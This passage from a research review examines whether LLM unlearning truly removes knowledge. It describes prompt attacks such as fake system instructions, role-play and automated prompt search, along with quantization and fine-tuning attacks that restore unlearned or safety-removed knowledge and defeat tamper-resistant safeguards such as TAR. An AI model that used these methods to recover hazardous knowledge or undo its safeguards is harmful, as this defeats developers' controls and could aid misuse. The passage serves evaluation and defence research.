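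Prompting clearly recovered unlearned knowledge only from the ELM model. Picking the best of ten rewordings will raise a score by a point or two by luck, so most of the other increases are weak evidence of recovery. RepNoise and GradDiff had also lost a lot of general ability, which could explain some of their resistance to prompting.

ELM was vulnerable to a single prompt style, unrelated filler text in one particular language placed before the question. This raised accuracy by 18 to 25 points in all five ELM models that Jang and colleagues tested, which were built on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3. English and Latin filler had much less effect. Translating the question into the language that worked didn't raise the Zephyr model's accuracy, so the language alone doesn't explain the effect, and nobody has established what does. The filler did better than all five prompt attacks in Che and colleagues'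 study, some of which ran thousands of passes through the model. The best of those attacks brought ELM only to 38%.

The logits help show whether refusals or gibberish were masking correct answers. The RMU version of Zephyr printed a valid letter for only 37% of questions, and 39% of those answers were right. Its logits were right on only 30% of all the questions, so they revealed little knowledge that was missing from the printed text. ELM printed a valid letter for most questions and still scored about 30%. Jang and colleagues also found that five example questions, one of the most effective techniques in the 2024 study, recovered no knowledge from RMU or ELM. This fits the idea that the examples had mainly taught the earlier models to answer in the right format.

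As a second check, Jang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. With the filler text in place, probes could read the answers from the ELM model's activations, so the prompt had restored the computation inside the model as well as its output. Probes found nothing useful in the RMU model under any prompt. They call this "robust" removal, but that is too strong, because direction ablation recovered everything from an RMU model in which the logit lens had also found nothing. Their results support the narrower claim that ordinary rewording doesn't get around RMU's noise.

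### Eight prompt styles on invented authors

Unlearning looks much worse when it is judged on written answers, at least in the headline numbers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the TOFU authors, then used four methods to unlearn two of them, who were covered by 40 questions. A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote prompts in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

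| Prompt style | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system instructions | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Hypothetical framing | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
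| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The base model, presumably the copy that knew all the authors, averaged 87.5%. At face value, unlearning had hidden almost nothing. With only 40 questions, a single answer moves a cell by 2.5 points, so NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are effectively tied. Multiple choice scored well below the other styles for every method, and this gap is larger and more believable than the differences between those three methods.

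Gupta and colleagues also compared which questions leaked. Across 320 combinations of question and style, the correlation between any two methods' scores ranged only from −0.02 to 0.29, even though all four models started from the same checkpoint and might be expected to leak the facts it had learned best. Each method may leave different facts exposed, but random error in the judge's scores would also produce weak correlations, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

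Plain questions translated into seven languages leaked 2.95% of the time (33 of 1,116 responses). That is far lower than the rate for adversarial prompts, but the two were measured differently, and Gupta and colleagues caution that they are not directly equivalent. Here, a response counted as a leak if it scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in order, with the reference answer. A correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference. The leak rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese but 10% for German with every method, so the test may have been measuring the language of the reply. Gupta and colleagues give no score for the base model on the translated questions, which would have shown whether the test could detect a leak at all.

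### How many of the leaks were real?

Some of the correct answers certainly came from retained knowledge, because nobody would guess them. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a sentence about how one author's parents had shaped his style, and the AltPO model correctly named the French literary prize that the other author had won. The paper's main example is much weaker. A SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti, which could have been guessed from the name.

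To check the judge, one of the researchers read ten responses without seeing their scores and agreed with its decision on seven. Two of the three errors were false alarms. The SimNPO model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this answer 0.739, higher than the correct answer about the prize. The RMU model named an entirely wrong genre for the other author, and its answer scored 0.213. The third error was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

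Gupta and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L as support. This is only limited reassurance, because both measures can give high scores to the same wrong answers. TOFU answers are full sentences, and only a few words in each carry the secret. A response that copies the sentence but changes the occupations still shares most of its words with the reference. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) rejected ROUGE-L for TOFU in *Leak@k* because they found that it gave high scores to factually wrong answers.

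Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what such errors do to an attack success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share of responses that leak, TPR is the share of real leaks that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose the base model always revealed the answer, so that its measured rate of 87.5% is the judge's TPR. A measured rate of 75% would then mean a true rate of 86% if the FPR were zero, 67% if it were 50%, and 29% if it were 70%. In the audit, the judge flagged two of the four responses that the human considered harmless. Four hand-picked cases are too few to estimate the FPR, but they show that a high value can't be dismissed.

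The false-alarm rate would have been easy to measure with a model that never trained on TOFU's invented authors. Such a model can only guess, so anything the judge flags in its responses is either a lucky guess or an error. Gupta and colleagues did not report attack success for such a model, so 72.8% could mean that the NPO model had kept most of the facts or that it was writing plausible sentences about people with suggestive names.

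A separate experiment shows how large this baseline can be. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several versions of a small Llama model plain TOFU questions and sampled answers to each question repeatedly, with the randomness typical of a chat service. They counted a question as leaked if any of the sampled answers implied the correct one.

| Model | Leaked in one sample | Leaked in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
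| Original, taught all the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |

The retrained model had never seen the facts, but it still guessed 62% of them when given 128 chances. The NPO model recovered 74.5%, only about 12 points more. It had kept some knowledge of the facts, but reporting the 74.5% alone would have exaggerated how much.

The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between methods. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two models with the same true leak rate can receive different scores if the judge misclassifies one model's answers more often. AltPO produces false but plausible answers, the kind this judge wrongly marked as leaks, whereas it would rarely make that mistake with a method that leaves the model writing gibberish. The three-point gap between NPO and AltPO could come from these errors as easily as from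 a difference in what the models retain.

### Why forget quality can be high when answers are correct

The SimNPO model that named Kuwait City had a forget quality of 0.999 out of a possible 1. This sounds like a contradiction, but forget quality does not count how many facts a model has lost. Maini and colleagues built it from a "truth ratio", which they calculate for each forget-set question:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

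The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios for the unlearned model and those for a model that never saw the forgotten authors could come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value of 0.999 means that the test found practically no difference between the two sets of ratios, not that 99.9% of the knowledge is gone.

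With 40 questions, the test can easily miss a few facts that the model still retains. SPUL, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a prompt to suppress the answers, had a forget quality of 0.266 when Gupta and colleagues used 40 questions and about 0.001 when they used 400. Unlearning more authors is also harder, but a larger sample makes any remaining difference easier to detect.

The test also measures only the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten sentences, so the ratio can look right even if the model would still produce the fact in other words when generating text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that NPO-type methods tend to move probability from the forgotten answer to related wordings, which makes this failure more likely. A model that never saw the facts will also guess some of them, so a model with a perfect score may still give a few correct answers.

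### Searching for a prompt that works on each question

The attack used by Gupta and colleagues is modelled on REBEL, an automated search that tries far more prompts. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write variations on a question, sends them to the unlearned model and scores the replies. The highest-scoring prompts become the starting point for the next round. The search tries up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds and stops at the first success. The table compares it with asking the plain question once and with sampling 1,000 replies without any refinement.

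| Method | WMDP-Bio: plain | WMDP-Bio: 1,000 samples | WMDP-Bio: REBEL | TOFU: plain | TOFU: 1,000 samples | TOFU: REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | 32% | 66% | 93% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 51% | 85% | – | – | – |
| DPO | 28% | 58% | 69% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
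| AltPO | – | – | – | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| RMU | – | – | – | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |

UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own outputs, with the forgotten answers made less likely. The paper's text attributes the 93% to IDK+AP, but its table attributes it to plain IDK, so it is uncertain which of the two was so vulnerable.

The WMDP-Bio figures are weak evidence of retained knowledge. The model writing the prompts has access to the correct answer and the probability each option receives, and it keeps rewriting the question until the correct letter has the highest probability. With four options and thousands of attempts, that could often work on a model that knew no biology. Some of the rewrites also change the question's meaning. Rybak and colleagues used only 100 questions and, unlike Che and colleagues, did not require one prompt to work across the whole test. An attacker who didn't already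 know the answer could not tell which of the 4,220 prompts had produced it.

TOFU is a fairer test because the model has to write out the fact. The instructions forbid the prompt writer to include the answer, but it can still give hints. In one example, the question asked which genre an author specialized in, the answer was Star Wars, and the successful prompt asked about a "universe" instead of a genre. Repeated attempts can also succeed by chance. If a model had one chance in a thousand of guessing a fact each time, 4,220 independent attempts would produce at least one correct guess about 98% of the time. Rybak and colleagues did not run their search on a model that had never seen the fictional authors either.

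Their judge was much stricter than the one Gupta and colleagues used. It treated responses scoring around 0.8 as not leaked, and a manual check found no false alarms among scores of 0.95 or more. (The researchers did find one elsewhere. The "secret" was that no information was available about an author's next book, and the judge accepted an invented title.) The effect of strictness may be visible in the four methods that both studies tested on TOFU:

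| Method | Gupta and colleagues, average of eight styles | Rybak and colleagues, any prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 72.8% | 36.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 84.3% | 16.5% |

The second column is lower for every method, although it should be higher, since a question counts there if any of thousands of prompts worked. RMU leaks the most of the four methods in the first column and the least in the second. The studies used models of different sizes and unlearned different numbers of authors, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. But even a direct request got the "answer" about 80% of the time in the first study, while the plain question almost never did in the second, and wording alone seems unlikely to account for that.

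### Conversations, and the forgotten names themselves

All of these tests send one message at a time. *ST²U* (2026) instead opens with harmless conversation and asks for the target knowledge later. It found that this delay, like repeated sampling, exposed more of that knowledge in RMU models. It also extracted a lot from ICUL, which changes no weights and tries to suppress knowledge by putting examples with wrong answers in the prompt.

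A user may also be able to find out what a company removed without recovering any of it. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, studied methods that replace forgotten answers with refusals. Their attack fills question templates with candidate names and looks for these refusals. It needs the retained data but only ordinary access to the model, and it identified every forgotten name and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. This probably matters little for hazardous biology, since the topics are no secret, but if people have asked a company to forget them, the list of forgotten names is itself private.

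## Does quantization bring unlearned knowledge back?

Quantization can undo unlearning without anyone intending an attack. People who download open-weight models often quantize them, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. In 2024, researchers found that quantizing to 4 bits brought back much of the text that several unlearning methods had suppressed. Later tests often found much less recovery, or none. The best explanation so far involves how the software rounds weights during unlearning.

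### How rounding can cancel an edit

Quantization replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest point on a grid:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the grid step, which depends on the largest weight in the group that shares the grid. The step is 1/8 of that weight at 4 bits and 1/128 at 8 bits, which is sixteen times finer.

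Suppose the quantization step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the edit disappears. A grid sixteen times finer rounds them to different values, about 0.519 and 0.538. If most edits disappear, the quantized unlearned model is nearly identical to the quantized original and retains its knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) attributes the main danger to edits smaller than half a step, which often leave the rounded weight unchanged.

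Unlearning edits tend to be small because developers want to protect utility. They use learning rates of about $10^{-5}$ or lower, compared with the peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ that Meta used to train Llama-3-8B. They also add a retain loss that discourages large changes.

### The 2024 result

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on both versions of *MUSE*. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone and with one of two retain losses. GDR trains normally on the retain set, and KLR keeps the output probabilities on that set close to the original model's. Gradient ascent with GDR is the same method as GradDiff.

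The table shows how closely a model's output matched the reference text when it continued forget-set passages ("verbatim") and when it answered questions about them.

| Model | News, verbatim: full → 4-bit | News, questions: full → 4-bit | Books, verbatim: full → 4-bit | Books, questions: full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
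| GradDiff | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO + KLR | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |

Quantizing to 4 bits raised both scores for all four methods with a retain loss, while quantizing to 8 bits changed little. Gradient ascent without a retain loss stayed at zero only because it had destroyed the model. Quantization also reversed some of the damage from unlearning. After gradient ascent with KLR, for example, the score on questions about retained news rose from 23.1 to 45.8. As the rounding argument predicts, quantization made the models more like the original in general.

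Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. For example, gradient ascent with KLR is reported to go from 13% to 89% on Books. The 13% is a score of 13.0 divided by the original model's 99.8, but the 89% is a score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Dividing by the full-precision original in both cases gives an average of about 62% at 4 bits. Comparing with the quantized original is reasonable, since quantization damages that model too, but it makes the jump look larger.

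The verbatim scores are the stronger evidence. After quantization, NPO with GDR scored 66.0 on Books, compared with 13.6 for the retrained model, which had never seen the novels. The question scores are less clear because the range between the retrained model (24.1) and the original (36.8) is narrow at 4 bits. The paper also gives two full-precision question scores for NPO with GDR on Books, 13.4 in one table and 27.4 in another, though both tables give 31.9 after quantization.

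### A remedy, and what it costs

If quantization restores unlearned knowledge because unlearning changes the weights too little, larger changes should survive it. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which raises the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ and changes only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradients. Under SURE, NPO with GDR scored 0.0 on verbatim text from the books at both full precision and 4 bits.

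SURE also weakened some other abilities. At full precision, the same model's score on retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With GradDiff, SURE lowered a factual-knowledge score from 6.7 to 0.0. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate without restricting which parts could change, three of the four methods lost nearly all the retained knowledge. They also warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

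### Later tests disagree

Fan and colleagues quantized NPO and RMU models and tested them on two benchmarks. The *MUSE* Books scores measure question answering. The WMDP scores are percentages of correct answers, with MMLU measuring retained ability.

| Benchmark and method | Forgotten: full | 8-bit | 4-bit | Retained: full | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
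| Books, RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP, NPO | 28 | 28 | 28 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 27 | 27 | 26 | 60 | 59 | 56 |

NPO on Books shows the same rebound as in 2024. On WMDP, neither method's accuracy changed by more than a point. Both models' accuracy was close to chance, so it could hardly have fallen further, but it had plenty of room to recover.

Quantization lowered RMU's score on forgotten knowledge in Books from 24.44 to 8.16, but it also cut the score on retained knowledge by more than half, so the model had probably just become worse at answering questions. Zhang and colleagues had seen the reverse with RMU on Books. Quantization raised their model's score from 0.0 to 29.3 on forgotten knowledge and from 0.0 to 41.8 on retained knowledge, largely repairing a model that unlearning had broken.

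The original model, which had not undergone unlearning, also scored lower on questions about the books when quantized to 4 bits, falling from 59.4 to 36.8. A similar drop in an unlearned model is therefore not evidence that quantization deepened the forgetting. The general damage from quantization can also hide a recovery, if some knowledge returns while the model gets worse at expressing it.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, reran the six methods from 2024 on *MUSE*, and scores mostly fell at 4 bits. NPO with GDR fell from 54.6 to 41.2 on verbatim text from the books. They present the results as support for the rounding argument, but their table doesn't show the large rebound. Some of their models had unlearned too little to have much to recover, but that doesn't explain the result for GradDiff on Books. It scored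 zero on verbatim text at both precisions and, at full precision, kept most of the knowledge it was meant to retain. In the 2024 study, its verbatim score had risen to 17.9 after quantization.

Their remedy was to unlearn through LoRA at a higher learning rate and merge the result into the weights before quantizing. For NPO with GDR on Books, this raised the 4-bit score on retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. Because their baseline recovered so little unlearned knowledge, the experiment is better evidence about preserving utility than about preventing recovery.

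The largest test comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They used eight methods, with many settings for each, to make 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had unlearned 20 of the *TOFU* authors. They then quantized every model to 4 bits. Because their aim was to compare measures of unlearning, they report how stable each measure was, not how much each method gave up:

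$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are a model's scores before and after quantization, and a stability of 1 means no change. Among models that kept at least 80% of the original model's utility and counted as unlearned, stability averaged 0.934 for ROUGE-L and 0.924 for the probability of the true answer. A stability of 0.934 means, for example, that a score of 0.40 rose to about 0.46 or fell to about 0.35. NPO's jump from 2.10 to 30.30 in the table above would give a stability of 0.13. Large rebounds must therefore have been rare in this collection, although the averages could hide a few.

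Lee and colleagues chose the formula because it treats rises and falls alike. An earlier version penalized only rises, so a measure scored better whenever quantization impaired the model's writing. When they filtered the models by utility alone, ROUGE-L fell in many of them.

Two smaller reports give conflicting results for 4-bit quantization. *KUDA* (2026) introduces a representation-based method and finds no consistent recovery at 4 bits on *MUSE* or WMDP, only some loss of utility. *DurableUn* (Khan, 2026) tested seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 4-bit quantization restored forgotten content, while 8-bit quantization was harmless. None of the seven combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to quantization.

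### Why small edits should usually survive

The toy example is slightly misleading. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.54 to 0.56 instead, the rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. When weights lie evenly across the grid, an edit of 0.02 pushes about one in five over a rounding boundary, and the rounded values of those weights each move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) argues from this that small edits spread over millions of weights should normally survive, so something else must have gone wrong in the models that rebounded.

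Their explanation begins with training, before quantization. Many unlearning programs store weights during training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. A typical training step of 0.00001 is less than half of that, so the weight rounds back to its previous value and repeated steps don't accumulate. Only weights close to zero, where the gaps are smaller, can change. In the software that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never changed. Nearly all the edits were in weights smaller than about 0.004, where some 4-bit formats have only a few widely spaced levels.

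To test this, Yuan and Yuan reran NPO with GDR on *MUSE* News and changed only how the program rounded weights after each step. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the closer value more likely, so tiny steps add up on average. The verbatim score after 4-bit quantization was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. Those models had forgotten far more than a retrained model would, which could have masked a rebound, so they also compared models from earlier in training. In these earlier models, quantization raised the verbatim score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

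Another experiment trained a small *TOFU* model in 32-bit arithmetic instead of bfloat16 and allowed only 9% of the weights to change. 4-bit quantization raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26 points when these were the weights closest to zero, but lowered it slightly when they were random weights or the largest ones. Concentrating the edits in weights near zero is therefore enough to cause a rebound, whatever the reason for the concentration.

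### Which other explanations have evidence?

The size of the edits matters too. In a *TOFU* test, raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $1.4\times10^{-5}$ cut the rebound from 26 points to 7, although nearly all the edits were still in weights close to zero. On *MUSE* News, doubling the rate to $2\times10^{-5}$ almost eliminated the rebound. These *MUSE* results come from single runs, but they suggest that SURE works largely because of its higher learning rate.

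The 4-bit format also makes a large difference. The News models that scored 30.2 in FP4 scored only 1.4 in NF4, which has more closely spaced levels near zero. Lee and colleagues used NF4, which may be one reason their models were so stable. GPTQ, a method that adjusts the rounding to reduce errors, caused a strong rebound when each row of weights shared a grid and almost none when each group of 128 weights did. Zhang and colleagues reported a rebound with GPTQ but did not give their group size.

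Nobody has directly tested whether knowledge from recent fine-tuning returns more easily than knowledge from pretraining. That would require unlearning the same facts from models that had learned them in each way. Such a difference would explain why *MUSE* rebounds and WMDP doesn't, but other results don't fit. Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, a benchmark about famous people whom models know from pretraining. After gradient ascent, quantization raised the RWKU score from 27.6 to 49.3, while the original model scored 76.4. The 150 models had learned about the fictional authors in *TOFU* through fine-tuning, yet most changed little when quantized.

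The training software might explain the WMDP result instead. Yuan and Yuan found no serious rebound in Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which went from 34.0% to 33.4%. Most weights in the layers they trained were already close to zero, and at most 22% stayed frozen. It is unknown whether the same holds for the Llama models that Fan and colleagues quantized.

This freezing is widespread. Yuan and Yuan examined seven public unlearning repositories, and five by default stored weights in a way that causes it when run on a single graphics processor. *OpenUnlearning* froze 88% to 95% of weights on one processor, but its default setup for several processors keeps 32-bit copies, which avoids the problem. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned *TOFU* authors using NPO with ordinary rounding, FP4 quantization raised the average probability of the forgotten answers from 14%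 to 36%. With stochastic rounding, it rose from 2.9% to 3.6%. In a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, freezing kept GradDiff from unlearning much even before quantization.

Better rounding can damage knowledge the model should keep, because far more weights move at the same learning rate. When Yuan and Yuan switched GradDiff to stochastic rounding on a small Qwen model, the probability of retained answers fell from 86% to 26% before any quantization. They recommend counting how many weights moved during unlearning and, if most did not, changing the rounding and the learning rate together.

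## How do results change with the attacker's budget and the model?

TAR resisted attack better than the other seven methods that Che and colleagues compared, but they report that none of their fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 16 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model released by TAR's developers for 1,000 steps and brought its WMDP-Bio accuracy back above 60%. Other results also depend on the attacker's budget, and some depend on the starting model.

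### What makes up an attacker's budget

Papers often describe an attacker's budget as a number of steps, but at least five quantities matter.

| Part of the budget | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | More examples undo more of the unlearning, but may also teach the model new facts |
| Closeness to the forgotten facts | Related text usually restores knowledge faster, with the same risk of new teaching |
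| Number of steps | Long training can reverse changes that survive a short attack |
| Learning rate | Small steps may change too little, and large ones may ruin the model |
| Number of settings tried | The attacker needs only one success |

An attacker who lacks one resource can often make up for it with another. For example, Łucki and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, using either five hazardous examples or ten harmless ones.

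Papers tend to neglect the number of settings an attacker tries. If each setting independently has a one-in-five chance of breaking a defence, an attacker who tries ten has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging the ten results would still make the defence look strong.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

A large training set makes an attack stronger but harder to interpret, because the model might learn the answers from it. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by dividing the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing the facts in T would not help anyone guess those in V. For instance, knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They made the model unlearn both groups, then fine-tuned it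 on T and tested it on V. If accuracy on V returned, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. If it is zero, examining the unlearned weights would reveal nothing about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used accuracy on V after the attack as a substitute.

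The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and four sets of questions. Three sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The fourth covered random birthdays for invented people, which the model learned through fine-tuning. For each set, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The attacker tried six learning rates, with up to six passes through the data, and kept the best result.

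They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}$$

| Method | Facts from pretraining | Facts from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | At least 88% | Under 35% |
| RMU | At least 88% | High |
| Training on random incorrect answers | At least 88% | Under 35% |

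These results are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. The recovery rate makes an attack look more successful than the recovered share does, because it doesn't subtract the accuracy the model had before the attack. If unlearning lowered accuracy from 65% to 30%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a final accuracy of about 57% and a recovered share of about 78%. Training on incorrect answers also removed less knowledge to begin with, so its high recovery rate is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

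Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, fine-tuning restored much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

The birthday results were very different. A rate below 35% means accuracy after the attack was also below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same training. GradDiff and training on incorrect answers therefore left little sign of hidden knowledge. An earlier draft reported that the attack recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

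*TOFU* and *MUSE* may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be at removing knowledge learned in pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

The researchers also tested whether their attack could find knowledge that was definitely still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. The attack could still miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in its own part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

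### How small changes to an attack overturned two defences

The TAR and RepNoise papers both made strong claims about resistance to fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, tested it against 26 biology attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. It described TAR as robust to a wide range of them, but noted that resistance varied against LoRA-type fine-tuning and some learning rates. *Representation Noising* (2024) reported that RepNoise gave Llama-2-7B-Chat significant resistance to every attack tested. Its tests measured answers to harmful questions, not WMDP accuracy.

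Qi and colleagues began by repeating the developers' own attacks on their released models. The RepNoise test code had used the training examples in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as one with no defence.

Three attacks on TAR were also rerun, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of them failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. The best of the five new runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks. The developers' figures were within the range of the new results, so the difference came from running a highly variable attack too few times, not from misreporting.

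The results vary because the TAR model's gradients are extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, so an ordinary learning rate changes the weights drastically. Qi and colleagues suspect that this change breaks the model before it can recover its knowledge, so they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowered it slowly for the rest of the run. The attack then succeeded consistently. It still ran for 1,000 steps in total, so a budget stated only in steps would not have shown the difference.

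Fine-tuning attacks also worked without hazardous text, so the models cannot have learned the hazardous knowledge from the attack data. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set largely restored its WMDP-Bio accuracy, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless question-and-answer examples undid much of RepNoise's effect.

Averaging across attacks also made TAR look safer than it was. Qi and colleagues count 28 attacks in the original evaluation, 20 of which fine-tuned on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and both broke the defence. The main results reported the mean of all 28, which two failures barely change, but an attacker who knew about those failures would use LoRA.

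An early TAR model had a weakness that could be exploited without any training. It scored near chance on WMDP-Bio when given plain questions, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and extracted answers from the full replies. The developers then released a second version without this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in response to harmless questions such as what microbiology is.

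Better training also made the second version more usable than Che and colleagues' results for TAR suggest. It scored 5.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.8 for the original model, whereas their TAR model scored close to the minimum. But the second version's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

### What a systematic search finds

*TamperBench* cites a review that found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best ones withstand only several hundred.

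*TamperBench* automated the search for attack settings so that every defence was tested with the same effort. For each combination of 21 models and nine attacks, a program tried 40 settings, using earlier results to choose the next, for a total of more than 7,500 runs. The attacks included full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning on examples written in the style of jailbreaks, and changes to the input embeddings. Two of the attacks used harmless data.

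The study measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they had unlearned knowledge, so it can't show how well GradDiff or NPO would do. It is relevant to unlearning mainly because three of the defences, TAR, RR and LAT, also appear in unlearning studies.

Each response received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search could select settings that made a model compliant but useless, and one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

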